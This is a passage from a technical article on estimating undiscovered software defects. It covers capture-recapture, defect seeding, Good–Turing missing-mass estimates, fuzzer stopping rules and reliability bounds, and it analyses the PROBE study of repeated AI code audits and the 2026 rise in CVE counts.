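The formula gives less than half the number of missed bugs in the first experiment and about a quarter in the second. If θ for Ana and Ben were between 2.2 and 3.7, they would have missed 9 to 15 defects instead of 4.

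Neither value of θ is precise. Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of bugs from before and after merging, although they report that the two kinds were about equally common in their data. Song matched findings to planted errors automatically, by location and keywords, and didn't check the matches by hand. Both experiments also leave out defects that nobody has found, so the true dependence could be stronger.

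The estimate gets worse when both reviews come from the same model. When Song paired the Claude review with another session of the same model, the two together found only 64 of the 150 errors. The formula would give a total of 71 to 77, depending on which session was the second. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had three commercial models review hardware designs five times each. All five verdicts were the same on 93–94% of the designs. A team that treats repeated runs as separate reviewers will see almost complete overlap and may conclude that hardly any defects remain.

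A different model is a better second reviewer than another session of the same model, but its findings are still not independent of the first reviewer's. Song found that two sessions of the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, while two different models shared 37–46%. *PROBE* (2026) found that, in repeated AI audits, another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that GPT-5.6 Luna had missed in all nine runs, and an 87% chance of finding one that Luna had found every time.

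Giving each reviewer a different job may reduce the overlap. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) reports that correlations between agents specialising in different kinds of bug were only 0.05 to 0.25, and that each added agent found more bugs. Specialisation is a sensible way to organise reviews but a poor basis for capture-recapture, because it makes the estimate too high. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, so a low correlation could mean that the two effects are partly cancelling out.

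Human reviewers may also be losing some of their independence. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that separate reviews of the same research paper now make more of the same points, even among reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written. If two programmers ask the same AI model for help before reviewing a change, their two lists of defects may provide little more information than one.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that capture-recapture can work with automated reviewers. In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) used several machine-learning classifiers to search large document collections, and Chao's estimator to decide when to stop. The method did well in simulations on several datasets. But nobody can count all the latent defects in a large program to check an estimate, as a person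 can count the relevant items in a document collection by reading all of it.

### Planting defects on purpose

Another way to measure detection is to plant defects and count how many the reviewers find. Mills proposed this in 1972, and Briand and colleagues describe it as the first use of capture-recapture in software. The planted, or seeded, defects correspond to the marked animals.

Suppose a team plants 50 defects, and reviewers find 40 of them along with 120 real ones. They found 80% of the planted defects, so if they also found 80% of the real ones, there were 150 real defects and 30 remain:

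real defects in total = real defects found ÷ share of planted defects found = 120 ÷ 0.8 = 150

With only 50 planted defects, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 66% to 90%, so 13 to 61 real defects could remain.

The method's great advantage over comparing two lists is that the team knows about the planted defects everyone missed, so a shared blind spot lowers the detection rate if some of the planted defects fall into it. But planted defects have to be as hard to find as real ones, and Musa and colleagues objected in the 1980s that they are much easier to find. If the reviewers in the example had found only half of the real defects, 120 would remain instead of 30.

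Mahmud tested this objection by having 12 AI models review 42 hardware designs. Each design had a correct version, a version with a real bug, and a version with an artificial bug. The real bugs were usually written by AI models, while the artificial ones were small automatic changes, such as swapping one operator for another. The reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%), but missed the artificial bug in only 9 of 504 (1.8%).

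A team that measured detection with the artificial bugs would get a rate of 98.2%. At that rate, the 476 real bugs the models caught would imply about 9 missed bugs, but the models actually missed 28. Mahmud suggests that this is because an artificial bug changes one visible detail in otherwise correct code, whereas an AI-written bug sits in code that a model generated to look right.

The models also wrongly rejected about 22% of the correct designs. With seeding, a reviewer that rejects everything will "find" every planted defect, so a team should count a planted defect as found only if the reviewer identifies the actual problem. In Mahmud's main set of 114 designs, the models identified the actual problem in 94% of the faulty designs they rejected.

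Software studies suggest the same. *Evaluating LLaMA 3.2 for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models did very well on synthetic vulnerabilities and worse on ones from real projects. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) warns that planted vulnerabilities may leave traces, such as a sudden change of style, that help a model find them. It also points out that a reviewer who finds a real bug in the original code may be penalized for a false alarm.

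Replanting real bugs from a project's own history should work better, but the choice of bugs still matters. Suppose Claude Opus 5 has found 120 real defects in a program. If the team measures its detection rate on bugs that human reviewers once caught, the rate is about 80%, and an estimated 31 defects remain. If the team uses bugs that human reviewers missed, the rate is 64%, and an estimated 67 remain. The second set is the better guide to latent defects, because those have also escaped review. Even 64% is probably too high, because somebody did eventually find the bugs in that set.

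The bugs should also come from similar code. When Yang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on two large private code bases, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Finding bugs there more often required knowledge of the wider project, though this explained only about a fifth of the drop.

A team can also use planted defects to estimate θ and correct the two-reviewer formula. Suppose Ana and Ben's code contained 50 planted defects. Both found 20 of them, only Ana found 10, only Ben found 8, and neither found 12. For the planted defects, θ is then (20 × 12) ÷ (10 × 8) = 3, which raises the estimate of missed real defects from 4 to 12. This correction assumes that the two reviewers' findings are as strongly associated for real defects as for planted ones. The corrected estimate would also leave out the 40 invisible defects unless someone had planted defects of the same kind, which would require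 knowing about the blind spot.

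## How likely is the next user to meet an undiscovered defect?

A defect that every reviewer overlooks can make an estimate of the number of remaining defects badly wrong. It affects an estimate of how often users will meet undiscovered defects much less, because a rarely triggered defect adds little to that rate. Suppose a program has either no latent defects or 1,000, each of which affects one use in 10 million. After 1,000 trouble-free uses, testers can't tell which is true, but the chance that the next use goes wrong is small either way, at zero or 1 in 10,000.

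### A few defects cause most failures

Real defects vary widely in how often they cause failures. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces data that Adams published in 1984 on nine IBM products. Adams used a large database of problem reports to estimate how long each defect would take, on average, to cause a failure on one machine. The table shows his figures for one product. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because a defect's share of failures is proportional to its failure rate.

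| Average time to a failure | Share of defects | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

In one product, fewer than 2% of the defects cause about two thirds of the failures, while the rarest third cause less than 1%. The other eight products look similar, with 31% to 34% of defects in the rarest group.

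Suppose a program starts with 100 defects in these proportions, and its makers repair each one the first time it causes a failure. After customers have run the program for a million hours in total, about 80 defects remain, but the failure rate has fallen by 91%. The makers can learn a lot about the failure rate from that use, but little about the number of latent defects.

### Counting the defects seen once

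The standard estimate of the missing mass comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German naval codes, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Suppose testers of a new program send in 400 failure reports, and 12 defects appear in exactly one report each. Take any one report out of the pile and pretend that it is the next to arrive. It reveals a new defect only if no other report mentions the same one, which is true of 12 of the 400 reports. The chance that the next report reveals a new defect is therefore about 12/400, or 3%. With *s* defects seen exactly once in *n* reports, the Good–Turing estimate is:

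chance that the next report reveals a new defect ≈ s/n

The algebra shows why this works without knowing how many defects exist. If a defect accounts for a share *p* of all reports, it appears exactly once in *n* reports with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), and not at all with probability (1 − p)^n. Adding up over all defects gives:

- average of s/n = sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1)
- average missing mass = sum of p(1 − p)^n

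The two sums differ only in the exponent, so on average s/n equals the missing mass one report earlier. This holds for any number of defects, no matter how common each one is.

The 3% is a share of reports, and most uses of a program don't produce a report. If the 400 reports came from 20,000 sessions, with at most one failure in each, the chance of meeting a new defect in the next session is 12/20,000, or 0.06%. The method also requires counting every failure, including repeats. If each defect appears only once, s/n is 100% however good the program is. Many bug trackers merge duplicates, so automatic crash reports are a better source.

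### When to stop a fuzzer

A fuzzer can generate inputs forever, and if it has found no crashes, it is hard to tell how much it has missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed using Good–Turing to decide when to stop. Crashes are too rare to count, so he counts paths, the different routes that inputs take through a program's code. He treats a newly found crash as a new path, so the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash.

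He ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of about 7 new paths per million inputs, or one every minute and a half. After 24 hours, it had tried 124.8 million inputs and 95 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimate fell to 0.8 per million, or one every 15 minutes. Someone who looked at the time since the last new path would have wrongly concluded that AFL was finding new paths faster, because that time fell from 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark to 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark.

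If the discovery rate fell smoothly between those two estimates, AFL should have found about 170 new paths in the second 12 hours, and it found about 150. Estimates of the number of paths still to find were much less accurate. After 12 hours, Chao's estimator gave about 1,430, but AFL found about 450 more by the end of the week. After 24 hours, the estimator gave about 110, but AFL found about 300 more by the end of the week.

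Böhme notes that these probabilities hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. They don't describe how users behave. A fuzzer that tries random dates would find the leap-day defect almost immediately, but people testing the live renewal service between March and December would never trigger it. A fuzzer may also spend hours on malformed images that no ordinary user would open. Neither the fuzzer's inputs nor ordinary users' inputs represent those of an attacker, who chooses them deliberately.

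Fuzzers also adapt during a run. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and builds further inputs from them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that this raises the chance of finding a particular bug as the run continues, so an estimate based on the whole run can be too low. One remedy it proposes is to count only the inputs tried since the fuzzer last changed its collection of saved inputs.

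The Good–Turing estimate can also be far too high if testers count small pieces of code instead of whole paths. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which four pieces of code have been covered exactly once after 99 runs, so the estimate is 4%. The hundredth run enters a long unexplored branch and raises that count to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece of code. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%.

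In tests on real programs with the fuzzer's learning switched off, the chance of reaching new code in the database SQLite fell to 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. The new method would have stopped the fuzzer after 7 minutes, and Good–Turing after 356. Neither method's estimate was close to the chance of finding a bug, because most newly reached code doesn't contain one. In four programs with known bugs, the average error was 120 to 3,600 times the true chance for Good–Turing, and 40 to 350 times for the new method. A team that stops at a chosen threshold is therefore being very cautious about crashes, but the estimate doesn't measure the actual risk.

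### An upper bound that fails half the time

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply s/n to human testers and call it a conservative upper bound on users' risk. They reason that some defects reported once are common and were reported only once by chance, yet s/n attributes all of them to the unseen part of the population. That makes s/n too high on average, but only slightly, since it differs from the missing mass by one report's worth of testing.

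A team deciding whether to release has only one sample and can't average over many. In the paper's simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, s/n averaged 29.3% after 25 reports, and the true chance of meeting an unseen bug averaged 27.7%. But s/n was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples, so it was a poor upper bound.

With 100 reports the figure rises to 89%, but in about 89% of those samples the testers had already seen all 20 bugs. The true risk was then zero, so any estimate would have covered it. In the other 11%, at least one bug was still hidden, so the risk was at least 5%. For s/n to reach 5%, at least five bugs would have to appear exactly once, which almost never happens with 100 reports. The bound therefore failed in nearly every sample where a bug was still hidden.

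Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that s/n is noisy and that a team can add a margin for sampling error. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) gives limits for this that hold with any chosen probability, but limits that cover every possible mix of defects are wide. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error of Good–Turing is about 0.61/n, which for 400 reports means a typical error of about 4 percentage points. The earlier example has only 12 once-seen defects, many fewer than the worst case, so its typical error is probably nearer one point. A cautious team would then plan for about 5% instead of 3%.

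The paper also presents needing no operational profile as an advantage of s/n. Nobody has to write the profile down, but the testers still have to use the program as later users will. If they never use it on 29 February, more reports won't help s/n account for defects that appear only on that date.

### Defects behind other defects

Some defects are unreachable until a team repairs another one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare the blocking defect to a closed door. Only users who reach the door could meet the defects behind it, so together those defects can affect at most as many users as the door does. The two researchers conclude that s/n automatically covers the hidden defects too.

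Suppose 400 people each try a program once. A crash at login stops 200 of them, and 12 others each meet a defect that nobody else reports, so s/n is 3%. The team repairs the login crash, but the next screen also crashes for the same kind of user. Half of all new users will meet a defect that no tester had seen, about 17 times the supposed upper bound of 3%.

The reasoning about doors is correct, but it only limits the hidden risk to the share of users who hit the door, here the 50% who meet the login crash. The formula s/n omits this share because many people reported the crash. A bound that still held after the repair would have to add it to s/n, giving 53%. The paper says that each estimate applies to the software in its current state, so the formula is valid for the unrepaired program but not for the repaired version a team would release. After repairing a common crash, a team needs new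 reports from the repaired version.

### When testing finds no failures

If testers see no defects, s/n is zero, which is clearly too optimistic. They can instead calculate an upper limit on the failure probability. If each run fails with probability *p*, then *n* runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n, so after *n* failure-free runs testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. For example, a thousand successful calls of the leap-day function with random dates give a limit of 0.3%. The true probability is 0.07%, which is below the limit even though the defect is still there.

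After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 4.6/n at 99% confidence. Littlewood calculates that showing a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 failure-free runs, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of that size on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The runs have to resemble real use, and somebody has to check that each result is correct.

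Very low failure rates take too long to confirm by testing. Regulators commonly require the most critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting that with 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear on one machine, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

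Growth models don't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure curve of one experimental program to the target. They estimated that the team would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that there is too little information, and that a better model can't make up for it. Littlewood's rule of thumb is that a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* hours without failing.

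Faster computers help up to a point. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives only one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini agree that simulation has made much longer tests feasible, but the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the method for judging answers are correct. Popular software can also accumulate billions of hours of use quickly, since 100 million users need only 30 hours each, but the users are then doing the testing and encounter any defects themselves.

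What to do is less clear when a test run fails and the team repairs the defect. Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the runs since the repair, because the repair may have made the program worse. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the whole history, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing.

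After a failure, whether it is more cautious to restart the count of successful runs or keep the history depends on when the failure happened. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. In a simple calculation, restarting requires 3,000 more successes, while keeping the history requires about 4,740 runs in total with only one failure. If the failure came on run 100, keeping the history requires 4,640 more runs and is the stricter choice. If it came on run 2,500, keeping the history requires only 2,240 more, so restarting is stricter.

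### A worst case for any mix of defects

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, found a way to limit the failure rate without recording any failures, provided that somebody can estimate the initial number of defects. Suppose a defect causes failures at a rate of λ per hour, and the team repairs it after its first failure. The derivation has three steps:

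1. The defect survives *t* hours of use with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is λe^(−λt).
2. This contribution is largest when λ = 1/t. More frequent defects have probably already gone, and less frequent ones do little harm. The largest value is 1/(e × t), where e is about 2.718.
3. *N* defects can therefore contribute at most *N* times as much:

expected failure rate after t hours ≤ N/(e × t)

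With 100 defects and 10,000 hours of use, the limit is 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.0037 failures per hour, which is one failure every 270 hours. This is a limit on the average, so a particular program can exceed it by chance. If all 100 defects had the worst possible rate, about 37 would remain undiscovered, give or take 5, and the actual failure rate would be above the limit about half the time.

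Real programs should usually fail much less often than the limit, because their defects don't all have the worst possible rate. With 100 defects in the proportions that Adams found, the expected failure rate after 10,000 hours is about 0.00009 per hour, roughly a fortieth of the limit. After a million hours, the expected rate is about a third of the limit, because more of the remaining risk then comes from defects near the worst rate.

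The formula is also fairly robust to errors in *N*. If the true number of defects is twice the estimate, the limit should be twice as high. But growth curves that fit the same data can imply 30 remaining defects or 990, which makes the failure rate just as uncertain.

Evidence that a small program is probably free of defects is especially valuable. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) shows that a program with a 10% chance of containing a defect has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs. A method that relies on failure-free testing alone gives only a 1% chance of running without failure for 100 times as long as the test. Testing can't supply the 10% figure, so it has to come from another source, such as a mathematical proof of the program or the record of similar programs.

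The limit assumes that people use the program the same way throughout, and that repairs work and add no new defects. If the team needs three failures to diagnose each defect, the limit triples. For code added later, hours of use count only from when the team merges it. Suppose a team merges new code with another 100 defects into the program that has run for 10,000 hours. After 100 more hours of use, the limit for the new defects is 0.37 failures per hour, 100 times the limit for the old ones.

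## How do the estimators perform on real repositories audited by AI?

Researchers can check these methods only on code whose defects have had time to surface. The best such data come from *PROBE*, an October 2026 study by the company LogicStar.ai and ETH Zurich, which also produced some of the repeated AI audits mentioned earlier. The team took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and listed the defects in that code that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had AI agents audit the old code without seeing the fixes. Researchers can use the data to try growth curves and capture-recapture on the same code and see whether they agree.

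### Twenty projects from January 2025

The projects use Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and contain about 1.14 million lines of code, excluding tests. Mostly with the help of a language model, the team identified 4,296 bug-fixing commits among 13,254. These commits fixed 4,763 separate bugs, and the team kept the 2,457 it could trace back to the January 2025 code. That is about 2.2 defects per 1,000 lines, counting only those that people fixed within 18 months. Earlier examples assumed one latent defect per 1,000 lines, which is therefore too low for projects like these.

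The list contains errors. The team checked 100 of the defects by hand and rejected 12. An AI agent rejected 17 of the same 100, but the team had rejected only 6 of those, so they kept the whole list.

Agents that audited an entire project in one session found less than 1% of the listed defects. Dividing the code into 740 small groups of files and auditing each in its own session raised that share roughly tenfold. Nine models audited all 20 projects this way, and a tenth model, Claude Opus 5, audited five of them. The table shows some of the results.

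| Model | Findings | Share of listed defects found (recall) | Share of findings on the list (precision) | Findings judged real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | Not checked |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 6,675 | 16.9% | 6.7% | 95% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 64% |
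| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium effort | 2,774 | 7.6% | 7.0% | 89% |

Across all 20 projects, no model found more than 20.8% of the listed defects, and at most 8.1% of any model's findings were on the list. But a finding can be missing from the list only because maintainers hadn't fixed the bug by July 2026. The team therefore gave 900 findings to a panel of AI judges, which had to demonstrate each bug on the old code. The panel confirmed about 85% of the findings it could decide.

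That figure is probably somewhat too high. One of the researchers graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and was unsure about 43. Where both reached a verdict, they agreed 93% of the time, but in all nine disagreements the panel accepted a finding that the researcher rejected.

More reasoning effort per audit mostly produced more findings of about the same quality. Luna's recall rose from 5.3% at the lowest effort setting to 17.3% at the highest, while its precision stayed near 7%.

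### Agents read code and maintainers see failures

Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that handles some but not all supported kinds of input made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only on a particular platform or software version, and more bugs that a person has to notice on a screen.

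*PROBE* suggests that people tend to fix bugs they run into while using the program, whereas agents find faults in its logic. An agent would be well suited to finding the bug in the leap-day function, because the mistake is visible in one line and a single input triggers it. Maintainers would probably learn of it only when renewals failed.

Bug type does not fully explain the difference. Even among bugs of the same type, the share of another Luna run's findings that one Luna run also found was typically about six times the share it found of the bugs maintainers fixed.

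If agents' findings match future fixes as often as they match the current list, maintainers will fix only 21–27% of them within ten years of the snapshot. More than two thirds of the real defects among them would still be there. Many of these defects probably almost never cause trouble, like the rarest third of IBM's. Others may matter but go unfixed because maintainers are short of time or unaware of them.

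### Three curves through the same fixes

The team fitted three curves to the fix times of the 2,445 defects from the 17 projects with enough data. They measured time in bug-fixing commits, for much the same reason that Musa used execution time. Maintainers made between 175 and 378 of these commits a month.

The exponential curve, used in the Goel–Okumoto model, assumes that every remaining defect has the same chance of repair at each step. The Weibull curve lets that chance rise or fall over time. The lognormal curve allows for many defects that take an extremely long time to fix. Each curve implies what share of all fixes falls within the 18 months, and the insurers' correction uses that share to calculate the eventual total.

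To test the curves, the team refitted them to the first half of each project's fixing history and predicted the number of fixes in the second half. The actual number was 1,049.

| Curve | Predicted for second half | Error | Fixed within 5 years | Fixed within 10 years | Fixed eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 928 | −11.6% | 5,195 | 7,197 | 13,030 |
| Weibull | 957 | −8.8% | 5,326 | 7,471 | 15,089 |
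| Lognormal | 1,008 | −3.9% | 5,884 | 9,389 | 747,859 |

This was a fairly easy test, because the team supplied the total number of fixes and each curve only had to divide it between the two halves. Guessing an even split would have given about 1,220 fixes in the second half, 17% too many. A forecaster at the halfway point would have known of only the 1,396 fixes made by then. Scaling the predictions to that number gives errors of roughly −19% for the exponential curve and −7% for the lognormal.

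The curves' five-year totals differ by only 13%, but the largest eventual total is 57 times the smallest. The curve that predicted best gives the least believable total, because 747,859 defects would mean two defects for every three lines of code. Half of those defects would remain after the first 6 million bug-fixing commits, which would take the busiest project, the SQL parser sqlglot, some 9,000 years at its rate of about 650 a year.

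Rejecting the lognormal curve wouldn't show that the other totals are right. The data contain only the dates of fixes made within the 18 months, so any curve with the right shape over that period fits equally well. Such a curve could end on the last day and imply no further fixes, or continue past it and imply any number. The 2,445 known defects therefore set a lower limit on the total but no upper limit. The data also exclude defects that maintainers never fix.

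### Ten audits by the same model

The team also ran Luna's audit ten times with the same instructions. The runs produced 27,737 findings, or 7,472 after merging duplicates. The team then counted how many findings appeared in exactly one run, exactly two, and so on up to ten. The jackknife and Chao's estimator also use such counts, which give some information about findings that no run has reported yet.

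They compared three models of the pool:

- In the first, the pool is finite and every finding has the same chance of appearing in a run. The best fit was a pool of 7,577 findings, each with a 35% chance. Fewer than one of them should then appear in all ten runs, but several hundred did.
- In the second, the pool is still finite but the chances vary, so some findings can be common and others rare. This fitted much better, but it still couldn't match the counts, even when the researchers pushed the chances as close to zero as their settings allowed.
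- In the third, called a stable-beta process, the pool is endless. A stable core of findings appears in most runs, and beyond it there are always more findings, each rarer than the last.

Statistical tests rejected both finite models by a very large margin. They did not reject the third, endless model, though its p-value for Luna was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.064). Five runs of Muse Spark gave the same ranking of the models, with the endless model further from rejection (p = 0.36).

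The endless model reproduces Luna's totals closely. It implies that the tenth run added about 295 new findings and that 100 runs would produce about 17,000. The first figure is useful for planning because it suggests that about one in ten findings from an eleventh run would be new. The second has the same weakness as the lognormal total. The tests rule out only two particular finite models, because ten runs can't distinguish an endless pool from a finite one with many very rare findings.

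If new findings really did keep coming forever, most of them would eventually have to be false. A fixed body of code contains a finite number of real defects, so once the agents have reported those, anything new must be a mistake. With *U* real defects and *K* distinct findings:

share of false findings ≥ 1 − U/K

If the code had 10,000 real defects and repeated audits reached 40,000 distinct findings, at least 75% of the findings would be false. Nobody knows *U*, so we can't use the formula to calculate what share of the findings so far are false. The formula also applies to the combined list rather than to a single run, since each run can report the same real defects again.

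Other experiments support the idea that false findings accumulate. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had AI auditors review short programs repeatedly and used hidden tests to determine which were defective. Eight readings by one model flagged 30% of the defective programs and 16% of the correct ones. Twenty readings by models from three families flagged 48% and 36%. Some flags on programs counted as correct may have been justified, because the hidden tests can miss defects.

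Findings that recur across runs are more likely to be real, but they can still be false. In *PROBE*, findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs matched the maintainers' list 10.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for findings from a single run. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran each security scan five times with each of five model set-ups. Of the 158 model findings that matched one from the conventional scanner their company sells, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared only once. But in all 25 scans of one small program, the models reported a database vulnerability in a function that only prints its input.

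### 4,650 defects or 35,000?

The two estimates below apply the two-reviewer formula to *PROBE*'s published figures. *PROBE* doesn't do this calculation.

The first treats two Luna runs as the two reviewers. After merging duplicates, each run has about 2,640 findings, and two runs have about 1,500 in common:

N = 2,640 × 2,640 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 4,650

Two runs together have about 3,780 different findings, and the formula implies that they missed about 870. But ten runs found 7,472, so the two runs missed at least about 3,690, more than four times the estimate. The true number could be much larger.

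The estimate is too low because both runs come from the same model and tend to produce the same findings. The odds ratio θ must be at least 4.3 here, compared with 3.7 in Song's experiment with two different models. A similar problem could easily go unnoticed in a smaller audit. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that two runs of the same model shared 35–83% of their combined list of confirmed security findings, depending on the model. If both runs had the same number of confirmed findings, the formula would imply that together they had found 77–99% of everything there was to find.

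Using all ten runs helps only partly. With the frequency counts that the endless model implies, the jackknife estimates a total of about 10,100 defects and Chao's estimator about 11,400. If the endless model is right, the number of defects found would exceed both estimates after about 30 runs.

The second estimate treats one Luna run and the maintainers as the two reviewers. Luna found 7.6% of the 2,457 listed defects, or about 187:

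N = 2,640 × 2,457 ÷ 187 ≈ 35,000

This estimate is probably too high. Luna and the maintainers tend to find different kinds of defect, which raises the estimate just as using specialised reviewers would. False entries on either list also raise it. If 11% of Luna's findings and 12% of the listed defects are wrong, removing them lowers the total to about 27,000. Easy defects that both reviewers find lower the estimate, but the data don't show by how much.

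The same calculation, with the same kind of correction, gives estimates between about 25,000 and 33,000 for the nine models whose findings the panel checked. These estimates would be similar even if they were all far too high, because the models all differ from the maintainers in similar ways.

The two overlap estimates also count different things. The first covers everything Luna might report, true or false, while the second is meant to count defects that either Luna or a maintainer could find. Both leave out defects that neither Luna nor the maintainers can find.

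### What repeated scans never reach

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of this last problem in *The History Is the Detector*. Their scanner, built at IBM, uses fixed rules to pick out suspicious places in the code, then asks an AI model to judge each one. They ran it ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library. Each run reported between 125 and 147 locations. Together, the runs reported 243 distinct locations, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

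A version of Chao's estimator put the total at about 302 locations, which suggests that the ten runs had found about 80% of them. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues state that this estimate covers only what their scanner can report. Of the 21 vulnerabilities later disclosed in that version of Pillow, the ten runs had reported only 4. Another 16 never reached the AI model, usually because no rule picked them out. The locations are also unconfirmed, so some may not be vulnerabilities.

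Combining scanners can catch some of the defects that each one misses. The same team ran five set-ups, including three from other organisations, on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL with 64 known vulnerabilities. The best set-up found 33, and all five together found 43. None found the other 21, so any overlap estimate based on these scans would have had no data on them. In Dong's experiment, models from six families failed to flag 32 of the 110 defective programs in forty readings. For most of the 32, two AI raters judged that the written instructions didn't determine what the program should have done, so an auditor had little chance of recognising the defect.

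The programming language matters too. The languages in *PROBE* are memory-safe, which means they prevent errors such as reading past the end of an array. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva et al., 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 vulnerabilities, 45 of them in C, which lacks this protection. Each model made four passes over the relevant files. The typical model found 81% of the JavaScript vulnerabilities and 31% of those in C, and nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C. The estimates for the 20 projects may therefore be a poor guide to operating systems and other software written in C. The *HoF-Bench* results may also overstate how well AI auditors perform, because the researchers' company sells AI vulnerability detection and its own system originally found all 95 vulnerabilities.

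They may also be a poor guide to new code. The 20 projects date from January 2025, before coding agents were widely used, so most of their defects are probably human mistakes. If agents tend to leave the same kinds of defect in code that they miss when auditing, an AI audit would find a smaller share of the defects in AI-written code than in human-written code, and two such audits could still agree closely.

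## What happens to forecasts when AI speeds up bug finding?

All the estimation methods described so far rely on the defects people have found, and in 2026 people began finding many more. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE records by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Such counts can rise because people search harder or report more of what they find, but fitting a growth model to them would produce a huge estimate of the vulnerabilities still undiscovered.

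### Three reasons for a rise

The number of vulnerabilities recorded in a month is roughly a product:

records per month ≈ latent vulnerabilities × share found that month × share of finds that get a record

Suppose there are 100,000 latent vulnerabilities, searchers find 5% of them a month, and 80% of the finds get a CVE number, which makes 4,000 records in the first month. That count would be 16,000 if there were four times as many latent vulnerabilities, or if searchers found 20% a month instead of 5%. After that month, 380,000 vulnerabilities would remain undiscovered in the first case, but only 80,000 in the second, and searchers would be finding those much faster. Recording every find would raise the count only from 4,000 to 5,000, unless somebody also recorded old finds.

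Better reporting could explain most of the growth in CVEs early in 2026. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) compares January to April with the same months of 2025. GitHub, which assigns CVE numbers to many open-source flaws, issued 3,528 more than a year earlier, and VulnCheck issued 811 more. Together these nearly equal the net increase. Gamblin attributes GitHub's rise to a larger team and a campaign to assign CVE numbers to old advisories. According to AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026), GitHub said the increase was spread across many reporters and projects, which could result from either better reporting or faster bug finding.

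The number of advisories is more informative, because giving an old advisory a CVE number doesn't create a new advisory. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,492 reviewed GitHub advisories for 2026 by 23 September, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 in each year from 2023 to 2025. OpenClaw, the largest contributor, accounted for only 629. A larger team may have reviewed more advisories, but giving CVE numbers to old ones can't explain the whole increase.

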